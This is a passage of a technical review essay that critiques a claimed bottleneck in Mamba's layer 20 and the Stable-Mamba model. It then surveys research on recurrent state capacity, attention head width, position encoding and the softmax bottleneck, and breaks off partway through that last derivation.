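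It is equally hard to interpret the entropy peak as narrowness. In their conference slides, Mohan and colleagues equate high entropy with "diverse information flow" and low entropy with a bottleneck. By that rule, the bottleneck would be in layers 22 and 23, where entropy is lowest, and layer 20, where it peaks, would be the least likely location. In the paper, they use the opposite rule and count it as a success that Stable-Mamba's entropy at layer 20 is 22% lower.

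The intervention also changes most of the coordinates rather than a small subspace. It multiplies 590 of 768 (77%), or 690 (90%) if the longer list is correct. The subspaces that Tang and colleagues patched in Llama-3-8B took up less than 2% of the residual stream.

The entropy peak also appears in larger models, which is better evidence that something unusual happens at this depth. According to the slides, it is in layer 40 of 48 in Mamba-370M, layer 41 of 48 in Mamba-790M, layer 43 of 48 in Mamba-1.4B and layer 53 of 64 in Mamba-2.8B, always between 82% and 90% of the way through. The peak is therefore unlikely to be an accident of one training run. But the last layers of any language model have to turn their representations into predictions, so a change in statistics near the end could be normal and doesn't indicate a lack of capacity.

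For the claim to hold, the tasks must also need more information than the layer can carry (premise 3). Mohan and colleagues estimate neither how much information layer 20 can carry nor how much any of the benchmarks requires.

### Removing the layer

Some evidence suggests that the selected activations matter, as premise 1 requires. Mohan and colleagues ablated subspaces related to factual knowledge and measured perplexity, which rises when a model assigns a lower probability to the correct text. In Mamba, perplexity rose for all nine types of fact they tested, by amounts ranging from 46% for a place's continent to 475% for its capital. In GPT-2 Small, a similar ablation lowered perplexity for seven of the nine. Mohan and colleagues summarise the effect in Mamba as a 394.1% increase, but that is the figure for one type of fact, a programme's original TV network. The nine increases average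 about 198%.

When the researchers removed whole layers or groups of coordinates and measured next-token accuracy instead, the result was very different.

| What they removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 63.5% |
| Layer 18 | 56.5% |
| Layer 19 | 33.0% |
| Layer 20 | 77.0% |
| Layer 21 | 32.0% |
| Layer 22 | 8.0% |
| Δ-sensitive coordinates in layer 20 | 78.0% |
| Random coordinates in layer 20 | 50.0% |
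| High-variance coordinates in layer 20 | 42.0% |

Mamba predicts the next token better without layer 20. Mohan and colleagues conclude that the layer restricts the flow of information. They suggest that it amplifies some subspaces too much and suppresses others, so both removing it and steering it can help. But each Mamba layer adds its output to its input, so when layer 20 is removed, layer 21 still receives everything that layer 19 passed on. If performance improves when information takes this other route, the information doesn't have to pass through layer 20, and premise 2 fails. The layer may harm performance without being narrow.

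The researchers multiply most of the coordinates by 5, but if the layer really amplifies some subspaces too much, the obvious remedy would be to shrink those subspaces.

The results for the Δ-sensitive coordinates also conflict with those for single coordinates. Removing them together raised accuracy by 14.5 points, but removing them one at a time lowered it by more than 2% in 435 of 668 cases. These results could both hold if coordinates cancel one another. For example, if two coordinates contribute +5 and −5 to a score, removing either one shifts the score by 5, while removing both leaves it unchanged. For this to explain the results, most of the layer's coordinates would have to cancel in this way. The effect of removing one coordinate would then be weak evidence of whether amplifying the whole group will help, but the researchers relied on it for that purpose.

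The random control raises a similar doubt. Mohan and colleagues don't give the size of the random group. If it also had 668 of the 768 coordinates, the two groups must share at least 568, and it would be surprising if removing one raised accuracy to 78% while removing the other lowered it to 50%. If the random group was smaller, the comparison isn't a matched-rank control.

#### The role of the bias

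The strongest evidence that the model depends on layer 20 is that ablating it produces a KL divergence of 813, compared with 1.0 for each neighbouring layer. KL divergence measures how much the model's predicted probabilities change. The paper doesn't give units, but an average of 813 nats per token would mean that the ablated model assigns probabilities of around e^−813 to the tokens the intact model predicts. The figure is therefore more likely a sum over many tokens or a ratio to some reference value.

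A large KL divergence also doesn't show whether the predictions became worse. The appendix attributes the same figure of 813 to ablating dt_proj.bias alone, which supposedly changed 45% of predictions. That result could be consistent with the benefit of removing the whole layer, because a layer with the wrong bias uses the wrong time steps and adds a misleading output to the residual stream, while a removed layer adds nothing.

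Mohan and colleagues call the bias a "master gate" because it controls the layer's time step. Its gradient during training was about 11 times smaller than those of the layer's other parameters, so it hardly changed. They conclude that training froze it "at an optimal value". We would expect a small gradient at an optimum, but if the bias is already at its best value, steering shouldn't need to correct it. The slides instead attribute the bottleneck to a bias that "collapses" and routes all tokens through one narrow subspace.

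The researchers also tested groups of activations, which they call circuits, by copying them from one input to another. The circuits had low sufficiency scores, and the researchers conclude that Mamba's behaviour is distributed over many circuits working together. This conclusion is also hard to reconcile with the claim that a small number of dominant subspaces carries the information.

### The gains from steering

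To choose the multiplier, Mohan and colleagues tried 17 values on all 590 coordinates at once. Some of the resulting next-token accuracies on The Pile are below. A multiplier of 1 leaves the model unchanged.

| Factor | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 37.0% |
| 1 | 47.0% |
| 1.5 | 43.0% |
| 2 | 47.4% |
| 3 | 46.0% |
| 4 | 47.2% |
| 5 | 48.5% |
| 10 | 47.0% |
| 20 | 41.6% |
| 100 | 28.7% |

The best factor gained 1.5 points. But accuracy fell by 4 points at a factor of 1.5, recovered at 2 and fell again at 3. A real effect of scaling would probably change more smoothly, so random variation of a few points seems likely. The best of 17 noisy results will usually look somewhat better than the baseline. The table doesn't include the final setting, which multiplies some coordinates by 5 and others by 2.

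The table also conflicts with the removal experiment. Multiplying the 590 coordinates by 0.1, which almost removes them, lowered accuracy by 10 points. Removing the 668 Δ-sensitive coordinates, which include these 590, raised accuracy by 14.5 points. Both experiments used The Pile, but the unchanged model scored 47.0% in one and 63.5% in the other, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. The samples or the places where the researchers intervened may have differed. Without knowing which, we can't tell whether the layer needs more activity or less.

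The results on IFEval, a benchmark for following instructions, are also inconsistent. Mohan and colleagues report in the text that steering improved Mamba's performance there by 17.5%, the largest gain on any of the six benchmarks. But in their table comparing steering targets, the model scores 72.5% both without steering and when steered at layer 20. Its score falls to between 59% and 69% when other layers are steered, to 67% with random coordinates in layer 20, and to 33.5% with high-variance coordinates. They say that steering the chosen coordinates "preserves" the baseline, so this table shows only that their choice does the least damage. Steering a layer that has little influence on the answers would give the same result.

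The text also gives an average gain of 23.32% for Mamba over the six benchmarks, which can't be right if the largest gain was 17.5%. One figure may be in percentage points and the other relative to the baseline. In the slides, Mohan and colleagues describe a gain of about 23% as an average that excludes cases near the top or bottom of the scale, and the gains as improvements in next-token accuracy. IFEval normally checks whether a whole response follows its instructions, such as staying within a word limit, so these scores aren't comparable with ordinary IFEval scores.

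It is also unclear what the researchers multiplied. According to the written procedure, they scaled a vector of 768 numbers at each token, but a diagram in the appendix marks the part of the layer that computes Δ as the steered component. In the one-number example with A = −1, multiplying Δ = 0.1 by 5 would reduce the share of the old state that survives ten tokens from 37% to 0.7%. Shortening the layer's memory in this way would be a surprising way to improve performance on long inputs. Scaling the 768 numbers would instead make the layer's output larger without changing its memory.

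Multiplying the activations also partly explains other measurements that seem to confirm the benefit of steering. The share of active features in a sparse autoencoder rose from 18.75% to 60%, but a feature counts as active when its value exceeds 0.1. Scaling the activations by 5 could raise a feature from 0.03 to 0.15, making it active without adding any new information.

### Stable-Mamba

Steering adds no dimensions, so only a retrained model could show that widening the layer helps. Mohan and colleagues trained Stable-Mamba from scratch on The Pile to confirm that the bottleneck was holding Mamba back. It differs from Mamba in seven ways:

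- Three recurrent branches run side by side, each with its own state and parameters. Their initial decay values are 0.7, 0.9 and 0.98, so after ten tokens they retain about 3%, 35% and 82% of their content.
- A learned weighted combination of the branches replaces the single linear output.
- Sparse attention gives the model a summary of the whole input.
- Several learned gates select which features enter the branches.
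- A small network adjusts how strongly the layer compresses its activations.
- Learned factors rescale the gradients during training.
- Learned factors also rescale the residual connections.

Some of these changes do widen the recurrent state. In layers 19 to 21, each of the three branches has 32 state numbers per channel, so the state is six times as large as in a standard Mamba layer, which has 16 per channel. If the researchers had made only this change and compared it with the same change in other layers, the result would be direct evidence about premise 4, that widening the channel raises performance with all else equal.

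All seven changes were made together. Sparse attention alone could explain better results on long inputs, whether or not layer 20 was too narrow, because it lets the model use distant tokens without storing them in the recurrent state. The different decay values could also help by keeping some information for longer, even if the state stayed the same size.

The appendix attributes particular gains to each component. For example, it attributes an 18.4% reduction in perplexity on long inputs (from 15.2 to 12.4) to the three branches, and the lower entropy at layer 20 to sparse attention. Another table in the appendix gives the perplexity reduction as 23%. But the paper doesn't describe any model with only one of these components or with all but one, so these figures seem to compare the complete Stable-Mamba with Mamba and can't show which change caused which gain.

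#### The cost of the changes

The paper states that Stable-Mamba adds only 256 parameters, but a single gate multiplies the activations by a 768 × 768 matrix, which has 589,824 entries. In the appendix tables, a Stable-Mamba layer averages about 4.95 million parameters. Counted the same way, an ordinary Mamba layer has about 1.77 million, so the difference over 24 layers is roughly 76 million, more than half the size of the original model. The 256 may cover only small additions, such as the weights that combine the branches.

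The tables also show that Stable-Mamba needs 2.8 times as much computation per token as ordinary Mamba. Mohan and colleagues explain that it is only 9% slower because a graphics processor can run the branches in parallel. When they forced the operations to run one after another, it took 2.66 times as long as ordinary Mamba. This explains the speed, but the additional computation could still be improving the results. A fair comparison would train a larger Mamba, with as many parameters and as much computation as Stable-Mamba, on the same data. The paper reports no such model, and it doesn't mention training an unmodified Mamba alongside Stable-Mamba.

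### How long the inputs were

Mohan and colleagues present Stable-Mamba as an improvement for long contexts, but their inputs may have been fairly short. In their speed tests on LongBench v2, a third long-context benchmark, Mamba took 0.709 seconds at 1,444 tokens per second, which works out at 1,024 tokens, and the figures for Stable-Mamba and GPT-2 give the same length. LongBench v2 texts normally have about 8,000 words or more. GPT-2 can't process more than 1,024 tokens at once, so wherever Mohan and colleagues tested it on the same benchmark as the other models, they must have used short inputs or truncated them for GPT-2.

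The accuracy scores on this benchmark are also implausible. LongBench v2 consists of difficult multiple-choice questions, yet Mamba-130M, steered Mamba and Stable-Mamba all score 100%, and GPT-2 scores 95%. The three Mamba models' averages differ slightly because of differences in their confidence and how well it matched their accuracy. Multiplying activations can make a model more confident without making it more capable.

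The perplexity gain is the only result that the paper explicitly ties to inputs longer than 1,024 tokens. It comes from the complete Stable-Mamba, so it doesn't show that layer 20 was responsible.

### An experiment that would settle the question

Mohan and colleagues acknowledge that they studied mainly Mamba, that their pipeline might not work for other architectures or much larger models, and that other statistics might have worked better. They also say that neither steering nor Stable-Mamba removes the bottleneck entirely. They don't discuss the conflicts between their tables. The paper's ICML page has no reviews, and no reply or independent replication seems to have appeared by early October 2026.

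A first check would be easy because the code is public. One could repeat the removal of layer 20 on several million tokens of new text, then scale the layer's output by factors from 0 to 10 on the same text and at the same point in the layer. If accuracy is highest at 0, the layer hurts accuracy on this text. If it peaks at 5, the layer's output is too weak. If it peaks at 1, the reported gains were probably noise or an error.

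The claim about width requires training new models. The simplest set would have four versions of Mamba-130M, trained on the same data with several random seeds each:

| Version | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | The baseline |
| Larger state in layer 20 only | Whether widening this layer helps |
| The same increase in layer 10 only | Whether the location matters |
| The same number of additional parameters, but no larger state | Whether model size explains the gain |

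The test should vary the number of facts the model has to remember while keeping the input length constant. If layer 20 is a limiting bottleneck, the second version should do better than all the others, and its lead should grow with the number of facts. If the second and third versions improve equally, Mamba may benefit from a larger state, but layer 20 has no special role. To find out why Stable-Mamba does better, one would also train seven versions of it, each without one of the changes.

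The experiment should also test a rival explanation, which Das and Zhu discuss in *Understanding and Fixing Bottlenecks in State Space Models*: Mamba may favour recent tokens because its memory-decay values collapse into a narrow range. The proposed remedy fixes one dimension of the state as permanent memory and another as purely short-term memory, and lets the rest be learned. This changes how long the state retains information but not the size of the state. If this helped as much as enlarging the state in layer 20, the problem would be the range of time scales rather than the width of the layer.

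## Narrow channels and long-context performance

Testing a version of Mamba with a larger state in layer 20 would answer the question for only one layer of one model. Other researchers have widened or scaled narrow channels and measured how well models then use long inputs. These channels include the recurrent state that stores information from earlier tokens, the attention heads that retrieve such information, and the directions in which activations encode a token's position.

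### What a recurrent state can hold

Suppose a model reads n random tokens from a vocabulary of size V and then has to repeat them, so there are Vⁿ possible inputs. After reading the last token, a recurrent model has only its state to work from, so it can't produce more distinct outputs than its state has possible values. It therefore needs a state of at least n log₂ V bits to copy every input. *Repeat After Me* (Jelassi, Brandfonbrener et al., 2024) proves that a model whose state is more than one bit short of this fails on more than half of the inputs. A transformer avoids the limit because its KV cache grows with n.

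Each of Mamba-130M's 24 layers stores 16 numbers for each of 1,536 channels, or 589,824 numbers in total. At 16 bits each, the state holds about 9.4 million bits. A token from a vocabulary of about 50,000 takes 15.6 bits, so the state could in principle hold about 600,000 tokens.

To reach that bound, the model would have to use every bit of every number. Associative recall gives a more realistic estimate. In this task, a model reads pairs such as "A 6, B 3, C 7" and must answer "3" when it sees "B" again. Koren, Ben-Kish and colleagues (2026), in *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba*, studied how small Mamba models do this and found that the state works roughly like a hash table. The model turns each pair into a key vector k and a value vector v and adds their product to the state:

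S = v₁k₁ᵀ + v₂k₂ᵀ + v₃k₃ᵀ + …

Multiplying the state by k₁ retrieves v₁, plus a share of every other value whose key overlaps with k₁. Keys at right angles to each other don't interfere, but a d-dimensional space has room for only d of them. With more than d keys, the values interfere with each other, as features do in superposition. Koren and colleagues projected a trained model's random-looking state back onto the vocabulary and got a recognisable table of the pairs the model had read.

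From this mechanism they derive how often a simplified Mamba with L layers, activations of D numbers and N state numbers per channel recalls one of F facts:

recall ≈ Φ(√(LND / (F + LN)) − √(2 ln V))

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The state must grow linearly with the number of facts, but only logarithmically with the size of the vocabulary. With the dimensions of Mamba-130M, the formula gives 99% recall for about 5,700 facts and 50% for about 13,000. These figures assume a model trained only for recall. The formula also leaves out Mamba's gates and nonlinearities, though full single-layer models followed a similar curve and did somewhat better. The estimated capacity is far below 600,000 tokens but much larger than what pretrained models manage.

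### Failures long before the state is full

Jelassi and colleagues compared pretrained Mamba models with Pythia transformers of similar size. In one test, the prompt contained a passage twice, followed by its first word, and the model had to complete the third copy. When the researchers shuffled the words of each passage, even the largest Mamba, with 2.8 billion parameters, failed to copy any 300-token passage correctly. It also looked up numbers less accurately than a 410-million-parameter transformer when given a phone book with 70 or more entries. A shuffled 300-token passage contains fewer than 5,000 bits, and the largest Mamba has an even larger state than Mamba-130M.

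The copying score exaggerates the failure somewhat, because a single wrong token makes the whole string wrong. A model that got 98% of tokens right would copy a 300-token string perfectly only 0.2% of the time. But the transformers were scored the same way and did much better.

The team also trained models with about 160 million parameters from scratch to copy random letters. Transformers needed only about a hundredth as many examples as Mamba to learn to copy strings of up to 300 letters. In another test, the models trained on strings of up to 50 letters until they all copied those lengths perfectly. Mamba's accuracy then dropped to zero almost as soon as the strings became longer than 50 letters. Fifty letters contain only about 235 bits, so Mamba's state can't have been full.

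Two tasks separate the effect of input length from the effect of how much a model must remember. In both, Mamba was given a short sequence of letters and a longer string containing it, and had to output the letters that followed the sequence in the string. When the sequence was given after the string, Mamba had to remember the whole string, and it did poorly on strings longer than those in training. When the sequence was given first, Mamba could ignore everything that didn't match, and was accurate at every length tested. Its failures thus depend on how much it has to remember. But they begin at under 100 letters, so they come from how Mamba learned to use its memory rather than from how much it has.

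#### Explanations other than size

One explanation for poor long-context performance is the range of decay values, raised earlier as an alternative to the layer-20 claim. If a state keeps 90% of its content at each token, a token's contribution shrinks to 0.003% after 100 more tokens. If it keeps 99.9%, about 90% of the contribution remains, but the state is close to a plain sum over hundreds of tokens and changes little from one token to the next. *Understanding and Mitigating Bottlenecks of State Space Models* (2025) calls these problems recency and over-smoothing, and argues that a model needs a wide spread of decay values to avoid both. In its associative-recall tests, ordinary Mamba models retrieved poorly from long contexts, and adding layers made them worse. Adding layers helped once the decay value of one state dimension was fixed at zero, so that the dimension held only the current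 token.

Another explanation is that the fault lies outside the recurrent state. A short convolution mixes each token with its immediate predecessors before the token enters the state. *Achilles' Heel of Mamba* (2025) attributes Mamba's difficulty in matching a sequence with its reverse to an asymmetry caused by this convolution. A larger state wouldn't remove that problem. The evidence comes from small models and synthetic tasks, and the convolution is also useful. When Koren and colleagues removed it from a simplified model, associative recall failed completely, because the convolution joins each key to the value after it.

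Sun and Hsieh (2024), in *How much do contextualized representations encode long-range context?*, compared architectures by shuffling the early part of a text and measuring how far the activations for later text changed direction. In models with about 500 million parameters, the fully recurrent ones responded mainly to changes in nearby text, while hybrids that combine recurrence with attention encoded the whole text better. A recurrent state too small to hold the earlier text could explain this, but transformers with ALiBi, a position encoding that penalises distant tokens, also relied mainly on nearby text, even though their caches kept everything. The comparison is correlational, since the architectures differ in much more than their memory.

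### Widening the state

The best tests of state size come from linear attention, a family of recurrent models closely related to Mamba. Linear attention removes the softmax from ordinary attention, which lets a model sum the products of keys and values in a fixed-size matrix instead of keeping a cache. *Triadic Linear Attention* (2026) argues that newer variants only improve how a model manages this matrix, and that the matrix must grow to raise the limit on capacity. *Chain-of-Thought and Compressed Looped Transformers* (2026) found that a gated variant's recall rose steadily with the width of its state, and that the model needed a wider state to recall more pairs. Softmax attention was at least 99.9% accurate throughout.

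A wider state doesn't guarantee good recall. In that experiment, plain linear attention could handle only the smallest number of pairs, whatever its width. But *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention* (Lindqvist and Orvieto, 2026) found that plain linear attention was among the best variants, while gated variants learned more slowly. The two results suggest that details of training can matter more than width when there are few pairs to recall.

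Lindqvist and Orvieto also separated the effect of state size from that of the rest of the model. They trained single-layer models on associative recall with states of 256, 1,024 and 4,096 numbers and a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens. The models recalled about one key-value pair for every 32 numbers in the state, or roughly 8, 32 and 128 pairs. Accuracy declined smoothly beyond these numbers of pairs, as one would expect from interference between keys. Most models stayed close to the same ratio when they held the state size fixed and varied the number of parameters from 0.27 million to 4.4 million and the number of heads from 1 to 16.

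This is good evidence for premise 4, that widening the channel raises performance when all else is equal. The setup almost guarantees the other premises, because a single-layer recurrent model has hardly any other way to carry information from far back in the input, and the researchers chose tasks that exceed its capacity. On this task, the recurrent state is a bottleneck that limits performance. No comparable test has shown this for any of the subspaces in Llama, Claude or Mamba's layer 20, and Stable-Mamba changed too many other things at once to be a comparable test.

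These models use little of their theoretical capacity. Half the vocabulary consisted of possible values, so each answer carried 12 bits. At one pair per 32 numbers, the models stored about 0.4 bits per number, compared with the 16 bits in the counting argument.

#### Better recall with the same state

Ordinary language models may not reach this limit. Lindqvist and Orvieto used the ratio to predict that one layer with the state size of their language models, which have about 340 million parameters, could recall about 3,600 pairs. They then trained single layers of that size and tested them on 4,096 pairs in a context of 16,000 tokens. Plain linear attention recalled 3,018 pairs, and DeltaNet, which overwrites a key's old value instead of adding to it, recalled 3,442. When the task was to copy 4,096 random tokens, both got about 3,700 right. Kimi Delta Attention (KDA), with a state of the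 same size, got only 1,988 right because many of its channels failed to learn to keep their contents. State size therefore limits performance, but models with the same state size can perform very differently.

In the next test, a complete DeltaNet language model had to copy ordinary text. It received the correct preceding tokens at each step, so one mistake couldn't cause others. On passages of 2,048 tokens, DeltaNet predicted 56% of the tokens correctly, while a comparable softmax transformer predicted 95.4%. A model can predict about half of such tokens without having read the passage earlier, so DeltaNet got little benefit from having just read it, even though a single layer with a state of this size can hold more than 3,000 random tokens.

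Fine-tuning on copying raised DeltaNet's accuracy to 99.8% at 4,096 tokens, and training on longer passages raised it to 98% at 16,384. The size of the state can't have caused the original failure, because a state of the same size later held a passage eight times as long. However, accuracy on text that the model hadn't already seen fell from 49.4% to 22.4%.

The likely cause is that recall rarely helps a model predict ordinary text, so a model can do well on average without learning to retrieve distant information. Only 1.7% of tokens in the researchers' sample completed a rare pair of tokens that had already appeared in the same context. On these tokens, the linear models' loss was 0.12 to 0.22 nats higher than the transformer's. On all other tokens, the difference was between −0.02 and +0.04 nats.

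To make recall matter more, Lindqvist and Orvieto changed the last fifth of training in two ways. They copied some sentences to later points in the same context, and they gave up to five times as much weight to tokens that a model predicted much better with the full context than with only its most recent part. Across four linear variants, average accuracy rose by 18.5 percentage points at extracting facts from documents and by 5.2 points at answering questions about a text. Perplexity on other text rose by 2.0, so the models lost some general ability. KDA trained this way from the start reached 48.9% on extraction, against 52.1% for a normally trained transformer. Transformers also benefited from the new training, so this doesn't mean that recurrent models would match them under equal conditions.

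Both the size of the recurrent state and the way a model is trained can limit performance, depending on how much the state has to hold. Widening the state helps when a task fills it, but at the lengths where pretrained models have usually failed, better training can achieve a lot with the existing state. There is still no set of language models that differ only in state size and whose training rewards recall. Koren and colleagues found that, among pretrained models with 370 million to 2.7 billion parameters, the Mamba-2 model with the largest state retained the most facts, but these models also differ in other ways that come with scale.

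### The width of an attention head

A transformer keeps the whole input in its cache, but each attention head has to find the relevant tokens by comparing queries and keys with only d numbers each. For n tokens, let Q and K be n × d matrices with the queries and keys of one head as their rows. The scores before the softmax are

scores = QKᵀ / √d

Each row of the attention score matrix QKᵀ is a weighted sum of the d rows of Kᵀ, where d is the head dimension, so the matrix has rank at most d. With 100,000 tokens and a head dimension of 128, the score matrix is 100,000 by 100,000 but has rank at most 128. The softmax is nonlinear and can raise the rank, so this limit applies to the scores but not to the attention weights.

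The limit is clearest when d = 1. If three tokens have the keys 1, 2 and 3, a positive query gives the highest score to 3 and a negative query gives it to 1, so no query can single out the middle token. With d = 2, any number of keys can lie on a circle, and a query that points at one of them gives it the highest score. But with 100 evenly spaced keys of length one, the neighbouring keys score only 0.2% lower. Ignoring the factor of √d, the query would need a length of about 2,500 for the right key to score 5 points more than its neighbours, which gives it about 150 times the weight of either neighbour. If the 100 keys were at right angles to one another in 100 dimensions, a query of length 5 would be enough. A narrow head can therefore select one token among many only with very large queries or keys, and small errors in those vectors then matter more.

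In *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval*, Tokui, Yamaguchi and Kobayashi (2026) credit Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2020) with showing that narrow queries and keys can restrict the attention patterns a head can produce. To test whether this matters for long inputs, Tokui and colleagues trained transformers with 0.6 billion and 3 billion parameters from scratch. Three quarters of the layers could attend only to the last 512 tokens. In the remaining layers, they varied the head width and adjusted the number of heads to keep the total width the same, so the parameter count, computation and KV cache size stayed essentially constant.

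All models were trained on 100 billion tokens with a context length of 4,096 tokens, then on 8 billion with a context length of 262,144. The table gives their average scores on 13 RULER tasks at seven lengths from 4,096 to 262,144 tokens. For the 3-billion-parameter models, it also gives the scores after instruction fine-tuning and the average on eight short tasks.

| Head dimension | 0.6B, long context | 3B, long context | 3B, long context, fine-tuned | 3B, short tasks, fine-tuned |
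|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 31.3 | 35.9 | 48.3 | 49.7 |
| 256 | 35.5 | 36.7 | 51.8 | 48.6 |
| 512 | 41.2 | 50.9 | 58.5 | 50.5 |

Models with the widest heads did best at every context length and no worse on short tasks. Training loss barely reflected this advantage. Among the smaller models, those with heads of dimension 256 had the lowest final loss, although those with heads of dimension 512 were better at retrieval.

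The figures for the smaller models are averages of three runs that varied a lot. The 10-point gap between the narrowest and widest heads is about 1.8 times its standard error. Each 3-billion-parameter model had only one run, so the 15-point gap there has no error estimate. The pattern is consistent across model sizes and stages of training, but confirming it would take more runs.

#### Width or number of heads?

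This experiment widens each head, but it also reduces the number of heads from 16 to 4 in the smaller models and from 32 to 8 in the larger ones. Having fewer heads might itself help, for example by making each one easier to train for retrieval. Tokui and colleagues avoided this problem in one comparison, between two versions of the smaller model with eight heads each. The version with 512-dimensional queries and keys and 128-dimensional values scored 37.8. The version with 128-dimensional queries and keys and 512-dimensional values scored 31.3, no better than the model with 128 dimensions for all three. The difference between the two eight-head versions is about 2.3 times its standard error. This result supports the rank explanation, because queries and keys determine the attention scores, while values determine only what the head passes on.

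Other measurements suggest that the effect extends beyond the scores. The researchers repeated the long-context training with all query, key, value and output matrices frozen. Compared with the same models before that training, retrieval improved by 0.0, 4.0 and 7.4 points for head dimensions of 128, 256 and 512. Training the attention matrices as well added about 2 points in each case. Wider heads therefore help mostly because the rest of the network, such as its embeddings and feed-forward blocks, adapts better around them. This is compatible with a rank limit, since the frozen matrices still determine how many dimensions the adapted activations can use for matching. But the models with wider heads also had a higher effective rank in the middle of the residual stream, so they differ in more than their heads.

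The number of heads that specialise in retrieval hardly changed with head width. After long-context training, the smaller models had on average 7.0, 8.3 and 6.3 such heads, out of 96, 48 and 24. Models with wider heads therefore devote a larger share of the same attention budget to retrieval, which may be why they do better even if 128 dimensions are enough for each search. To separate the two explanations, one could keep the number of heads fixed, widen only the queries and keys of the retrieval heads, and add the same number of parameters elsewhere in a control model.

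### Position

Position encoding complicates the head-width result further. Most current transformers use rotary position encoding (RoPE), which groups the numbers in each query and key into pairs and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. If a query and a key have matching pairs of length one, that pair contributes

cos(ω × distance)

to their score, where ω is the pair's speed of rotation. For ω = 1, the contribution is 1 at a distance of zero, −0.99 at three tokens and 0.96 at six. Such a pair can help a head attend to a particular nearby position. It is of little use for recognising the same content at an unknown distance, because a match may add to the score or subtract from it.

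Tokui and colleagues rotate only 64 dimensions of each head in the layers with full attention. With their settings and the usual spacing of rotation speeds, even the slowest pair of dimensions turns once about every 540 tokens. For retrieval over thousands of tokens, a head of dimension 128 can therefore rely on 64 unrotated dimensions, while a head of dimension 512 has 448. Widening the head fourfold gives it seven times as many dimensions for matching content. Rotating fewer dimensions might provide some of the gain without widening the heads.

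#### Inputs longer than those in training

A transformer can also fail because of token positions, even when its memory is intact. Lindqvist and Orvieto fine-tuned a softmax transformer on copying. It copied perfectly at every length they tested up to 4,096 tokens, the longest in its training, but its accuracy was only 3% at 8,192 tokens. DeltaNet, which has a fixed-size state, still reached 62% at 16,384 tokens before any further training. Lack of storage doesn't explain the transformer's failure, because its cache held the complete passage. The model used RoPE, and the most likely cause is token distances it had never encountered in training.

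Jelassi and colleagues varied the position encoding but kept the task and approximate model size the same. They trained transformers to copy strings of up to 50 letters and tested them on longer ones. Transformers with ALiBi or no position encoding did much better than those with RoPE. A version in which some heads attend to only a few recent tokens and others attend to the whole context was almost perfect at 1,000 letters. Changing the encoding alters how the model uses position without giving it more dimensions.

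Sun and Hsieh found a related pattern when they tried more than 40 values of the constant that sets RoPE's rotation speeds in a transformer trained on contexts of 1,024 tokens. At a context of 4,096 tokens, settings with the same perplexity could differ greatly in retrieval accuracy and in how strongly distant text affected the activations. A stronger effect of distant text wasn't always better. Beyond their training length, transformers with RoPE took in too much distant information, including a lot of irrelevant material.

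#### Scaling one coordinate

Even on prompts within their training length, many models find a fact more easily at the start or end than in the middle. Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigate Position Bias in LLMs via Scaling a Single Hidden States Channel*, trace part of this bias to individual coordinates of the residual stream. They averaged activations over 2,000 random strings and looked for coordinates whose values rise or fall steadily with position.

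Researchers tested whether positional information in the activations affects retrieval by giving Mistral-7B a list of 50 key-value pairs and asking for one value. In layers 2 to 8, they stopped the tokens of the relevant pair from attending to anything before the pair, so that these tokens resembled the start of a prompt. The model then attended more to the pair in layers 15 to 20, which were unaltered, and answered more accurately. With this change, a pair in the middle of the list received almost as much attention as one at the beginning. Shifting a single coordinate of one pair's activations also increased the attention that pair received.

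To correct this, the researchers multiplied one such coordinate by 0.5, 0, −0.5 or −1 in the middle layers. This changes only how the last token attends to the rest. They chose the coordinate and factor for each model using a small set of retrieval examples. They then tested retrieval from 140 pairs, with the relevant pair at five positions, and ran LongBench, a broader set of long-context tasks.

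| Model | Retrieval, original | Retrieval, scaled | LongBench, original | LongBench, scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 55.6% | 63.8% | 33.3 | 33.6 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 71.0% | 53.9% | 29.1 | 30.4 |
| Vicuna-7B | 20.0% | 31.1% | 30.0 | 30.3 |
| Vicuna-13B | 62.2% | 73.1% | 35.7 | 36.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 94.2% | 94.2% | 43.8 | 44.3 |
| Gemma-7B | 82.3% | 97.5% | 25.5 | 25.7 |
| Qwen1.5-7B | 79.6% | 92.5% | 42.2 | 42.2 |
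| MPT-30B | 50.7% | 65.9% | 29.9 | 29.9 |

Retrieval improved by 8 to 15 points in six of the eight models, stayed the same in Mistral-7B and fell by 17 points in LLaMA-2-13B. The gains on LongBench were small, and Yu and colleagues suggest that position bias matters less for its tasks. Results on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, hardly changed in the three models they checked.

The intervention mostly moves the bias rather than letting the model use more information. In LLaMA-2-7B, accuracy rose from 78% to 95% when the relevant pair came last but fell from 78% to 64% when it came first. In Vicuna-7B, multiplying the coordinate by more than 1 drew attention towards the beginning of the prompt, while negative factors drew it towards the end. Accuracy was highest with factors between these two ranges.

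This coordinate mediates position bias, but the evidence suggests that it is not a bottleneck limiting performance. If the channel were too narrow, giving it more capacity should help, but these models improved when it had less influence. The main comparison was with the unmodified models and another method for reducing position bias, so it doesn't show how much scaling a randomly chosen coordinate would help after the same tuning. The bias also doesn't seem to be a permanent feature of transformers, since Yu and colleagues note that newer models such as Qwen2.5 are already nearly perfect on retrieval tests of this kind.

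## Output layers and feature rank

Every prediction a language model makes passes through its output layer, which is usually much narrower than the vocabulary. The last hidden layer plays a similar role in reinforcement-learning agents, which use it to compute how good each action is. Researchers have varied the width of both layers, which allows a direct test of premises 3 and 4.

### The softmax bottleneck

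A language model multiplies its final activation h, a vector of d numbers, by the unembedding matrix W, which has one row for each of the V tokens in the vocabulary. If we stack the final activations from many contexts as the rows of a matrix H, the scores for all contexts and tokens are

scores = HWᵀ

The rank of this matrix is at most d, for the same reason that the width of an attention head limits the rank of its scores. The softmax exponentiates the scores and divides each row by its sum. Each log-probability is therefore the original score minus a number shared by the whole row. Subtracting these numbers raises the rank by at most one, so the log-probabilities have rank at most d + 1. Yang and colleagues derived this limit in 2018 and called it the softmax bottleneck. If the log-probabilities of real text have a higher rank, no setting of the weights can reproduce them exactly.

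Suppose d = 2 and the vocabulary has four tokens, A, B, C and D, whose rows in W are the corners of a square: (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, −1) and (−1, 1). The rows for A and C add up to zero, and so do the rows for B and D. Whatever h is, the scores of A and C therefore have the same sum as those of B and D, which means that

p_A × p_C = p_B × p_D

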